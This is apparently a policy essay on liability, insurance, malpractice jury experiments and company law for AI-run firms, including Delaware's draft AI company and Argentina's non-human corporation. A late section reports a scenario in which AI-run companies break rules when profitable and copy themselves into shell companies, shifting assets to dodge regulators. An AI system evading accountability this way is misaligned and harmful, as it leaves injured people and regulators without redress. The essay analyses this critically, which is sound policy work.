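People in a firm tend to make different mistakes at different times. A human-run firm with 100,000 cases a year would expect about 100 damages awards, totalling $5 million. If the errors were independent, the number of awards would usually be between 80 and 120, so the firm could budget for them.

Software can repeat a fault whenever the same circumstances arise. A fault that harms one patient in 2,000 would produce about 50 claims from 100,000 cases, or $2.5 million. That is half the human-run firm's bill, but the claims could arrive all at once. Evidence that wins one claim would probably help to win the others.

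With the same average error rate, an AI-run firm can also face all its claims in a single year. Suppose it harms nobody for nine years, and then a faulty update harms one patient in 200 in the tenth. Its average over the decade is still one in 2,000, but in the tenth year it faces 500 claims totalling $25 million. If it charged $80 a case, it would take in only $8 million that year.

A thinly funded company may be unable to pay all the damages it owes. If it owes patients $2.5 million but has only $500,000, it pays out what it has and closes, and the patients receive 20 cents on the dollar. Liability has then cost the company $5 a case instead of $25. Its owners normally lose only what they invested, and the same would be true under Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI.

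Such a company also has less reason to become safer. Suppose a $5 check on each case would halve errors. A well-funded firm would gain from the check because it would save $12.50 a case in awards. The thinly funded company would gain nothing, because 25 claims would bankrupt it just as 50 would. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Human-run firms can have little money too, but a negligent doctor may also lose personal savings or a licence. An AI-run firm can start with few staff and no buildings, and if it fails, its owners might be able to use the same software in a new company.

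### Insurance and minimum capital

A legislature could require firms to keep enough money to pay likely claims. If a firm had to hold $2.5 million and its investors wanted a 10% annual return, the rule would cost it $250,000 a year. That is $2.50 a case for a firm with 100,000 cases, but $250 a case for one with 1,000. A flat minimum would therefore protect large firms from small ones, whether humans or AI run them. Regulators could avoid this by scaling the minimum with the number of patients, though they mostly apply capital requirements to banks and insurers, not clinics.

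Compulsory insurance would be cheaper for a small firm. The insurer pays claims up to the policy's limit, even if the firm has failed. The firm's premium covers its expected awards of $25 a case plus the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer can also require tests or charge more for a system that seems risky.

Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent of each other. If hundreds of clinics use the same AI model, one bad update could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have decades of records on doctors' mistakes and very few on mistakes by autonomous AI. An AI-run firm might therefore pay higher premiums than its error rate alone would justify, which would help human-run firms for a while. Better records should reduce the extra premium, but they would not remove the risk of a shared fault.

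Insurers have responded both by excluding AI and by selling cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business liability policies. Malpractice cover is usually separate, so these clauses would not necessarily leave a clinic uninsured for treatment errors. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

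Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. That is encouraging for AI companies, but a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every renewal in November, so the policy doesn't show what insurers would charge once the AI acts alone. Insurance exclusions for AI can also hurt human-run hospitals that use it, so they mainly favour firms that avoid AI.

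### What happens when a doctor ignores a correct AI?

A firm that keeps people in charge will sometimes overrule an AI that turns out to be right. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors might react.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, read by 652 adults, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed signs of lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

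| Version of the brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

When a doctor ignored a correct AI, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. If the five groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 11 points. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

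Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way the radiologist used the AI affected these judgments, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 adults a similar case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did (74 of 140). The second figure is close to the earlier study's result without AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes.

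These results imply that, with awards of $50,000, a missed bleed would cost a human-run firm an average of about $28,000 if it used no AI, but about $36,000 if it had overruled a correct AI. The AI could still offset this increase by helping radiologists miss fewer bleeds. If it flagged every bleed they still missed, it would need to reduce misses by about 23% to keep the firm's total liability costs from rising.

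The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to accept whatever the AI flags. This would cause some unnecessary scans, but those are much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. A firm that always defers to the AI is also less human-run.

Reading each scan before looking at the AI's result preserves the radiologist's judgement, but it uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. An AI-run clinic would not lose that time unless the law required it to have a radiologist. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms takes almost no time by comparison, and in the brain bleed case it removed the penalty.

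These experiments probably exaggerate how much one fact about AI would matter in a real trial. Participants read a short description online, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case. In every version, the radiologist had missed a real problem, so the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist.

Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor who had treated a patient with ovarian cancer. In each version of the case, an AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

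When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated the doctor an average of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers judged equivalent. The US results match those of an earlier experiment, reported in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants never rated accepting the AI's advice clearly worse than rejecting it, even when the advice departed from normal practice.

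The German doctors also rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31). German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so leaving these decisions to professionals might not remove the pressure to follow AI.

Avoiding AI may eventually create liability also. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include using AI. A patient could then argue that a competent doctor would have used it, and a firm without AI might lose the lawsuit for that reason alone.

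None of these experiments tested an AI-run clinic with no doctor. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors or health systems, because the doctor appears to control the technology. Jurors might therefore be more lenient toward a clinic with no doctor to blame, or they might be furious that a company had left a patient's care to software.

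### Doctors ask for protection

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move liability away from doctors. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October 2026 brief would assign responsibility based on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for the design of the AI, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

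The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, so a vendor can use one to pass the cost of its mistakes to customers.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to shield doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors by products they make doctors use.

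There is a good argument for shielding doctors from liability for an AI's mistakes, since a doctor who can't see why the AI made a recommendation, or whether its laboratory data were complete, has little chance of preventing the error. But a broad shield could weaken the case for having a doctor at all. Doctors who weren't liable for the AI's mistakes would have less reason to check its work, and an AI-run clinic could more easily argue that a doctor adds cost without adding any benefit.

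The shield might not save human-run practices much money either. Vendors would raise their prices for both human-run and AI-run customers to cover the extra claims.

### Utah's draft and the Cicero bill

Utah's draft law on clinical AI would give clinicians part of what the AMA wants. A clinician who acted on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

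Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it is by itself a breach of the standard of care, which would help practices that prefer to work without AI. But the presumption protects only clinicians who follow wrong AI advice, not those who reject correct advice. If jurors already tend to punish clinicians who reject correct advice, the presumption gives doctors another reason to defer to the AI.

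The draft would make the controllers of a system liable for malpractice if it acts before a clinician reviews its output. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. An AI-run clinic would therefore find it harder to argue that nobody was negligent because software made the mistake.

A patient could recover the full amount from any one of these controllers, which would also help when a company has too little money to pay what it owes. If a clinic with $500,000 owed $2.5 million, its patients could collect the remaining $2 million from a wealthy developer. The developer would have a reason to check its customers' finances and insist that they buy insurance. Sandbox agreements could not waive malpractice liability.

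These rules might also apply to human-run hospitals. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital that configures an autonomous system as one of its controllers. The hospital could then have to pay in full for a fault in software it didn't write.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would cap the non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, that AI companies in a state's regulatory sandbox have to pay. The institute argues that defining liability would give investors the certainty they need.

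A cap can provide certainty by leaving patients to bear more of the loss. Suppose $30,000 of each $50,000 award is for pain, and the law caps that part at $10,000. The AI-run firm would then pay $30,000 for each error, reducing its liability from $25 a case to $15. A human-run competitor without a cap would still pay $50 a case. However, many states already cap non-economic damages for doctors, and in those states the bill might just treat AI companies similarly.

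### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has chosen stricter rules for software. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. A person who suffers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm or property damage can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

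The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A maker can remain liable for faults that appear after the sale, such as those caused by its updates.

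These rules could favour human professionals, whose patients generally still have to prove negligence. Suppose only half of the human-run firm's harmful errors in the invented example were negligent. The awards against it would fall from $50 a case to $25. If every harmful AI error counted as a product defect, awards for them would also come to $25 a case, even though the AI made half as many errors.

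That probably overstates the advantage, because a wrong answer from an AI doesn't make the product defective unless the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The software's maker also bears the cost first, and would pass it on to both AI-run and human-run clinics. A human-run clinic would gain from the difference in rules mainly by using less AI.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. If an AI-run law firm missed a deadline and its client lost the right to collect a debt, the client would have to rely on national contract or negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly through access to evidence about high-risk systems. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.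 An AI-run law firm's liability for bad advice will therefore continue to vary between EU member states.

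## Must a company be run by people, and will governments compete to drop the rule?

Licensing and liability laws mostly allow an AI system to run a firm, provided that licensed people do the work reserved for them and somebody pays for mistakes. Company law more directly governs who is in charge. Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, though according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee 2024), the managers of other kinds of firm need not be. Britain's slightly weaker rule lets one company be a director of another but requires at least one human director.

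Rules that require people to run a company give courts somebody to punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a corporation acts through its directors and officers, so the people who control it can suffer when it breaks the law. No legal system has yet recognized an AI system as a legal person in its own right.

### What human directors have to do

Because directors manage the corporation's affairs, they owe it fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware's courts treat oversight as part of loyalty, so directors must also make an honest effort to find out about serious problems in the business and respond to them.

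The best-known case on directors' duty of care is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. A board that approved an AI system's merger plan just as quickly would be in a similar position. But the following year Delaware's legislature let corporations excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large corporations now do.

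Courts also presume that directors acted honestly and in the corporation's interests, and rarely second-guess their business decisions. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) discusses how this protection might apply to directors who rely on AI. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's officers and employees, or on a carefully chosen expert. An AI system doesn't clearly qualify, because the statute describes the expert as a "person". Directors might therefore be better protected if they pay a consultant to pass on an AI's advice than if they take it directly.

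Directors may delegate a great deal, but not all of their judgement. For example, they could let an AI system set prices and hire staff, but could not bind themselves to accept any merger it recommended.

Buying the software from a reputable vendor does not move this responsibility to the vendor, according to The D&O Diary's *AI governance is a fiduciary duty* (2026). Even so, few directors are held liable for poor oversight. In the leading Delaware case, quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, the court required a "sustained or systematic failure" and called this test "quite high". *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026.

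A Delaware board can consist of a single director. That person could read a quarterly report from an AI system, ask some questions, and leave every operating decision to the system. This AI-run corporation would probably comply with the law. In the earlier invented example, a compulsory human officer added only 50 cents to the cost of a case at a large firm, and a compulsory director would add about the same. So the human-director rule gives courts a person to hold responsible, but it does very little to protect human-run firms from AI-run competitors.

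### Could a company have no people in it at all?

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a simpler kind of firm with no board. Its owners, called members, can manage it themselves or appoint a manager, which can be another company. In Delaware, the members' operating agreement can remove fiduciary duties, but not the basic contractual duty to deal in good faith.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that these freedoms would let software control an LLC with no human member. Someone forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. They then transfer the program, its computers and some money to the company, and resign. If the LLC survives their departure, it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program determines everything it does without being a legal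 person itself.

The last step is doubtful because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has gone without members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these provisions as defaults that an operating agreement can override. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer answer that judges are unlikely to read statutes written for human businesses as allowing a company with nobody in it. As a fallback, Bayern suggests having two LLCs own each other so that neither is ever without a member. A court might well treat that as a sham, but someone would first have to bring a case, and a company with no human owners has nobody inside it to do so.

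Few businesses would want to go this far. A person who sets up a profitable AI-run company will usually prefer to keep the profits, and can do so by remaining its only member while the software manages it. Human-run firms would face the same competition whether or not that person remained a member.

An AI system may not be able to set up a company by itself. Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks one probably could not form an LLC today because the rules contain too many "human touches". But a person can file the papers and then let the AI system run the company. Rhee would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, which would keep human boards at the companies most people invest in.

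### Automated investment advisers

Financial regulators have already applied a fiduciary duty to a service provided by an algorithm. A robo-adviser uses software to pick a mix of funds for customers, based on their answers about income, goals and tolerance for risk, and to adjust the mix as prices move. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that gives investment advice owes its clients a fiduciary duty, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed in 2017 that this includes robo-advisers.

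The duty has cost some of them money. In 2018 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, partly because it had promised to watch for trades that could cancel a tax benefit and didn't. Such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using that service. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that held much of its clients' money in cash. They had not told clients that Schwab's own analysis showed this would leave them worse off in most market conditions. The SEC did not need to show that an algorithm had been careless or disloyal, because the firms had designed the products and made the statements.

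Regulators disagreed at first about whether software could meet an adviser's fiduciary standard. Massachusetts warned in 2016 that a fully automated adviser might be inherently unable to do so. Federal rules now require automated advice from one group of small firms, which can register with the SEC only if they give all their advice through an interactive website rather than through staff. Each of these firms must still name an individual as its chief compliance officer.

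A fiduciary duty can cover automated advice, but people ran Wealthfront and Schwab, chose the funds and approved the marketing. No regulator has yet had to apply the duty to a firm in which software also makes the management decisions. If one did, the duty would probably fall on the firm in the same way, which would protect clients without giving human-run advisers any advantage.

### One permissive state may be enough

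Even a strong rule about who runs a company would be hard to keep if firms could get their charters elsewhere. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, made this argument in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018). US states earn fees from the companies they charter. A company can choose any state and later move its charter to another by filing papers, without moving an office or an employee. Other states recognize the company and generally apply the law of the state where it is chartered to its internal affairs, including who may manage it.

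If 49 states require a human manager and one does not, a firm in any of the 49 can get its charter from the fiftieth and keep operating where it is. The 49 lose the charter fees and gain no protection, so each has a reason to drop its own rule. LoPucki added that states often don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they would struggle to tell which ones were AI-run. Identifying them became harder in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report their human owners.

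Delaware has a lot to lose if companies incorporate in other states, because their taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. *Proposed Changes to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025) describes how departures to competing states led Delaware's legislature to reconsider its company law. The legislature then made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend deals in which they have a conflict of interest. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform says this change followed threats by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to reincorporate their companies elsewhere.

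Some governments have also begun to compete for software-run companies. In 2021 Wyoming allowed LLCs managed by algorithms on a blockchain, and several other states have passed laws on similar organizations. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware replied "On it!" and linked to his state's plan.

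But LoPucki tends to understate the limits of this competition. Delaware has competed for charters for more than a century and still requires human directors, perhaps because investors value them or because nobody could offer an alternative until recently. States also have some choice about whether to recognize the rules of a company formed elsewhere. California applies some of its own shareholder protections to companies that do most of their business there, wherever they incorporated, although Delaware's courts have resisted this. A state could similarly refuse to let companies without a human manager operate there. It might face a constitutional challenge for burdening trade between states, and would certainly face complaints from local businesses that wanted to buy from those companies.

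### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's plan began with the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. Both houses passed it within five days. State senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. By June 2026 the state had a 36-page draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft had not been introduced by November 19 and would need a three-fifths vote in each house.

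The bill would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, managed by an AI agent "without routine human supervision". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, said an AIC could do anything a company can do, from selling coding services to filing lawsuits, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he laughed and said "fair enough", but he didn't think a real company would try. The draft explicitly excludes only banking.

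An AIC would have exactly one member, either a living person or a Delaware company, and would dissolve if it lost that member. This formally rules out Bayern's company with no members. One AIC could not own another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC could own one, and another company could own that LLC, so there might be several companies between an AIC and the nearest human.

The draft nearly reverses the human-director rule, because a person could manage an AIC only temporarily. If an AIC lost its AI manager, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve an AIC that had gone 30 days without one.

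The draft would also shift fiduciary duties to the member, who would owe the company duties of care and loyalty. It contains no such provision for the AI manager. Only the member could sue in the company's name, and if the AI manager made a series of careless decisions, there would be no director to sue.

AICs could operate only in the sandbox, which would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. A committee with ten voting members would decide which AICs to admit. The governor and the Secretary of State would appoint six of the members, and the Secretary would chair the committee. Because the Secretary is part of the governor's administration, the administration would have seven of the ten votes. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, but it could extend that deadline. By comparison, England's regulator took eight months to decide on Garfield, the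 small AI-based law firm.

Applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware's regulations and licensing requirements. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and the committee would have to accept the refusal. Utah's medical board had no comparable veto over Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, although the agency that enforces Utah's licensing law did have to sign.

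The draft's literal wording would also bar these companies from selling to consumers. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. It could sell bookkeeping to a restaurant but not acne cream to a patient or candles to a shopper, so it could not legally run a shop like Andon Market. This may be a drafting mistake, since the draft would also require the companies to tell customers how to make consumer complaints.

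The public would learn little about the tests while they were running. Applicants' records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and companies in the sandbox generally could not publicize complaints or the results of investigations. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test and could publish interim reports. A human-run competitor might therefore not find out what its AI-run rival had told the state to win an exemption.

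### What the fees would bring in

Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise its company revenue by 1%, or $20 million. A committee that examines applications one at a time will not admit nearly that many, and its application fees could only cover its own costs.

Delaware would make its money later, if it made AICs a permanent kind of company. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that she wants to move them from the sandbox into ordinary law if the tests go well, and that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Twenty thousand might not be many by then, because AI agents could start and run businesses far more cheaply than people do.

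LoPucki's account fits the plan fairly well. An official who values the fees is promoting the new form and would chair the committee that judges the tests. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that she wrote the best-known article in favour of the plan with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it with the state. But the sandbox, the agency veto and the ban on AICs owning one another show more caution than one would expect from a simple race for fees.

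### How strong is the liability shield?

Zeberkiewicz says firms would enter the sandbox to get a liability shield, which would protect the owner from the company's debts. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

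The member's protection from liability has several exceptions. The member would be liable if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the member did not know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have known. The member would also be liable for letting the company do business that they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

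The rules on money could matter more. The member would have to put in enough cash at the start to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The company's assets would always have to exceed its debts by at least that minimum, and the member would have to add more cash whenever they fell short. Creditors could enforce this duty.

In the earlier example, a company owes $2.5 million in damages but has only $500,000. If it were an AIC, the duty to add capital would apparently require its member, the owner, to cover the $2 million shortfall and put in the minimum as well. But a different clause frees the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

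If the duty to add capital prevails, the AIC largely solves the problem of thinly funded firms that can't pay for the harm they do. But its owner then has less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC, so few firms would have much reason to use it. If the shield prevails, Baker's criticism is strong. Jenkins notes in *Alternative Entities* (2026) that Ann Lipton, a law professor, has questioned whether the AIC would provide the intended protection at all. Jenkins also wonders why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

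### Is it better to have a company to sue?

Supporters note that AI agents are already doing business. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and said there is no clear party to hold accountable when agents make mistakes. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a ban would fail and the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A registered company would give injured people a named defendant with money set aside and a log of what the agent did.

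In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The company would answer for whatever any of those systems did in its name, because it is hard to say which "agent" broke a contract when an agent can run many copies at once, hand work to other agents or change its underlying model overnight. It would also have to disclose its human owners and publicly record any change of ownership, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, likewise argues that existing law leaves a gap, because courts need to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and find money to pay for it.

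These are good reasons to require a company but weaker reasons to shield its owner from liability, since an injured person would rather be able to sue both. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personality for AI could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Delaware's capital requirement would partly solve this problem if the minimum is high enough.

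An ordinary LLC can already give an AI-run business a name, a bank account and an address for lawsuits. The AIC mainly offers its owner more certainty about liability. In 2023 a federal court in California found that it could treat an organization run through blockchain software as a general partnership, in which each partner is normally liable for all the firm's debts. The owner of an AI-run firm could reasonably worry about unexpectedly becoming liable in a similar way.

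On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. A federal law requiring human managers would be the most direct answer to LoPucki, because companies would have no permissive state to move to, though they could still move to a permissive country.

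### Argentina's non-human corporation

In May 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina sent his country's Senate a bill that would go further than Delaware's. It would create a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but would not need any, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would replace company legislation in force since 1972. It would also let shareholders of a company incorporated in Argentina choose which country's governance law applied to it.

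The company would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from it. It is unclear what a company with no human shareholders would disclose. Delaware's draft at least requires a member who must contribute money.

Milei set out his reasons in a June *Financial Times* article, to which his minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. He wants to attract business by offering unregulated AI, the new kind of company and competitive taxes, which is open charter competition. He also argues that AI systems make independent judgements in unpredictable situations, so nobody would deploy them this way without limited liability. He compares the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and credits limited liability with making the Industrial Revolution possible.

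Weeks, in *An AI for a CEO?*, replies that the Dutch East India Company is a poor example to cite in favor. It could wage war, mint money and execute people, and its agents acted thousands of miles from anyone who could check them. In 1621 it killed, enslaved or exiled about 15,000 people on the Banda Islands to secure a monopoly on nutmeg. *A Company That Was Nobody* reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the bill would give machines an all-purpose key to the financial, economic and political systems. Milei answered by quoting Harari's own book on how people have always used fictions to cooperate.

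Milei's argument about limited liability is stronger than his account of the history. Investors back risky ventures more readily when they can lose only what they put in. But limited liability also leaves the rest of the loss with the people the company harms, who may live in another country and get none of the benefit. In December 2026 the non-human corporation was still a proposal.

### What a charter does not allow

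A charter lets a company exist, but the law where it serves customers determines what work it may do there. If Argentina's bill passed, a non-human corporation from Buenos Aires could perhaps sign a contract in Chicago, but it could not lawfully give therapy there, because Illinois reserves that work to licensed professionals. Delaware's committee could waive only Delaware's rules. Zeberkiewicz's example of an AIC filing lawsuits also needs a qualification, because a company generally has to hire a lawyer to appear for it in US federal court.

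Governments can compete over these local rules too, but more slowly. Utah has attracted AI health startups by relaxing its ban on unlicensed practice, and its own residents get the cheaper care and bear the risk. A startup can't use Utah's permission in Illinois, so Illinois's rule still applies there. Illinois might relax it if voters wanted Utah's lower prices.

Competition over charters therefore matters most in businesses that need no professional licence, such as online shops, advertising, software and bookkeeping, where the human-director rule is often the only law about who must be in charge. Repealing the rule wouldn't hurt human-run firms in those businesses much, because an AI-run rival could already comply by paying one person to serve as director. It would, however, remove a person whom a prosecutor could charge, and the public would lose that protection.

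The Delaware draft would let its committee make agreements with other states and countries so that AICs could operate there, and admit AI companies from those places in return. If a few governments agreed, the experiment could extend well beyond Delaware.

### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue that a charter can also help a firm break local rules and get away with it. Markovic (2026) describes their paper in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They imagine thousands of AI-run companies that do business in the US or the EU but are registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organizations governed by blockchain software. When a regulator pursues one of the companies, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new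 companies to hold those assets.

People have long used disposable companies to avoid responsibility. *Human Indignity* (2018) anticipated an automated version, in which one company creates another to do something illegal and then cease to exist. AI makes this easier because a copy of the software that managed the old company can manage the new one, so fraudsters don't have to find a trustworthy person to run each shell company.

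Hoel and Aguirre also point out that nobody can imprison an AI-run company. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a safety rule earns a firm $1 million, that regulators catch one offender in five, and that the fine is $3 million. The fine then averages $600,000 per violation, so an AI-run firm that cares only about money gains $400,000 by breaking the rule. A human manager would also have to consider a one-in-five chance of prosecution, which most people would not accept for a share of $400,000. If the AI-run firm can also halve what regulators collect by copying and moving assets, its gain rises to $700,000.

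A regulator could raise the fine to $5 million, which would remove the gain if offenders always paid. If they paid only half the time, the fine would have to be $10 million, and a company that keeps little money in any one place could not pay it anyway. In this respect, criminal law puts human-run firms at a disadvantage because it deters them more than it deters their AI-run rivals.

The argument assumes that the AI system will break the law whenever doing so is profitable. Developers train their models to refuse to help with crimes, though this doesn't always work. An owner who knowingly profits from illegal conduct can still go to prison, and executives rarely go to prison for what their companies do. The gap in deterrence is therefore smaller than the example implies, though it would be larger for a company with no human owner.

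It would also be difficult to prove an AI-run company's guilt. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and the evidence of an AI-run company's intentions might be in millions or billions of documents recording its reasoning, some of it in forms that people can't read. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would address this by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its data and training, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. In California, a related law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

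Hoel and Aguirre want governments to charter a company, or let it do business on their territory, only if a named person really controls it and answers for its conduct. Applying the rule to companies chartered elsewhere is meant to get around charter competition, but they have not worked out how far one country may restrict companies formed in another. They would also tie every AI agent to a human supervisor through a national registry, and use international anti-money-laundering standards to cut off AI-run companies from banks. Banks are a sensible place to apply pressure because a charter from the Marshall Islands is of limited use without a bank account. That pressure would work less well on the kind of company Cuban proposed, which would hold its money in a stablecoin.

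Markovic notes that Salib and Goldstein have argued the opposite, that giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. At least four US states prohibit legal personhood for AI, but those bans would not apply to an ordinary company managed by software.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Companies have found such people before. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 inhabitants, sold their services as directors to companies that wanted to appear to be run from there. A 1998 review for the British government estimated that they held about 15,000 directorships. Three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each, which would leave about an hour a year for each company if they worked 2,000 hours a year.

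## Do laws that require a human decision keep people in charge?

The Sark residents could serve as directors of thousands of companies because the law required a person in the post but did little to check that person's work. A law that requires a human decision applies to individual decisions, such as refusing a loan, so a firm that makes thousands of these decisions can't comply just by appointing one director.

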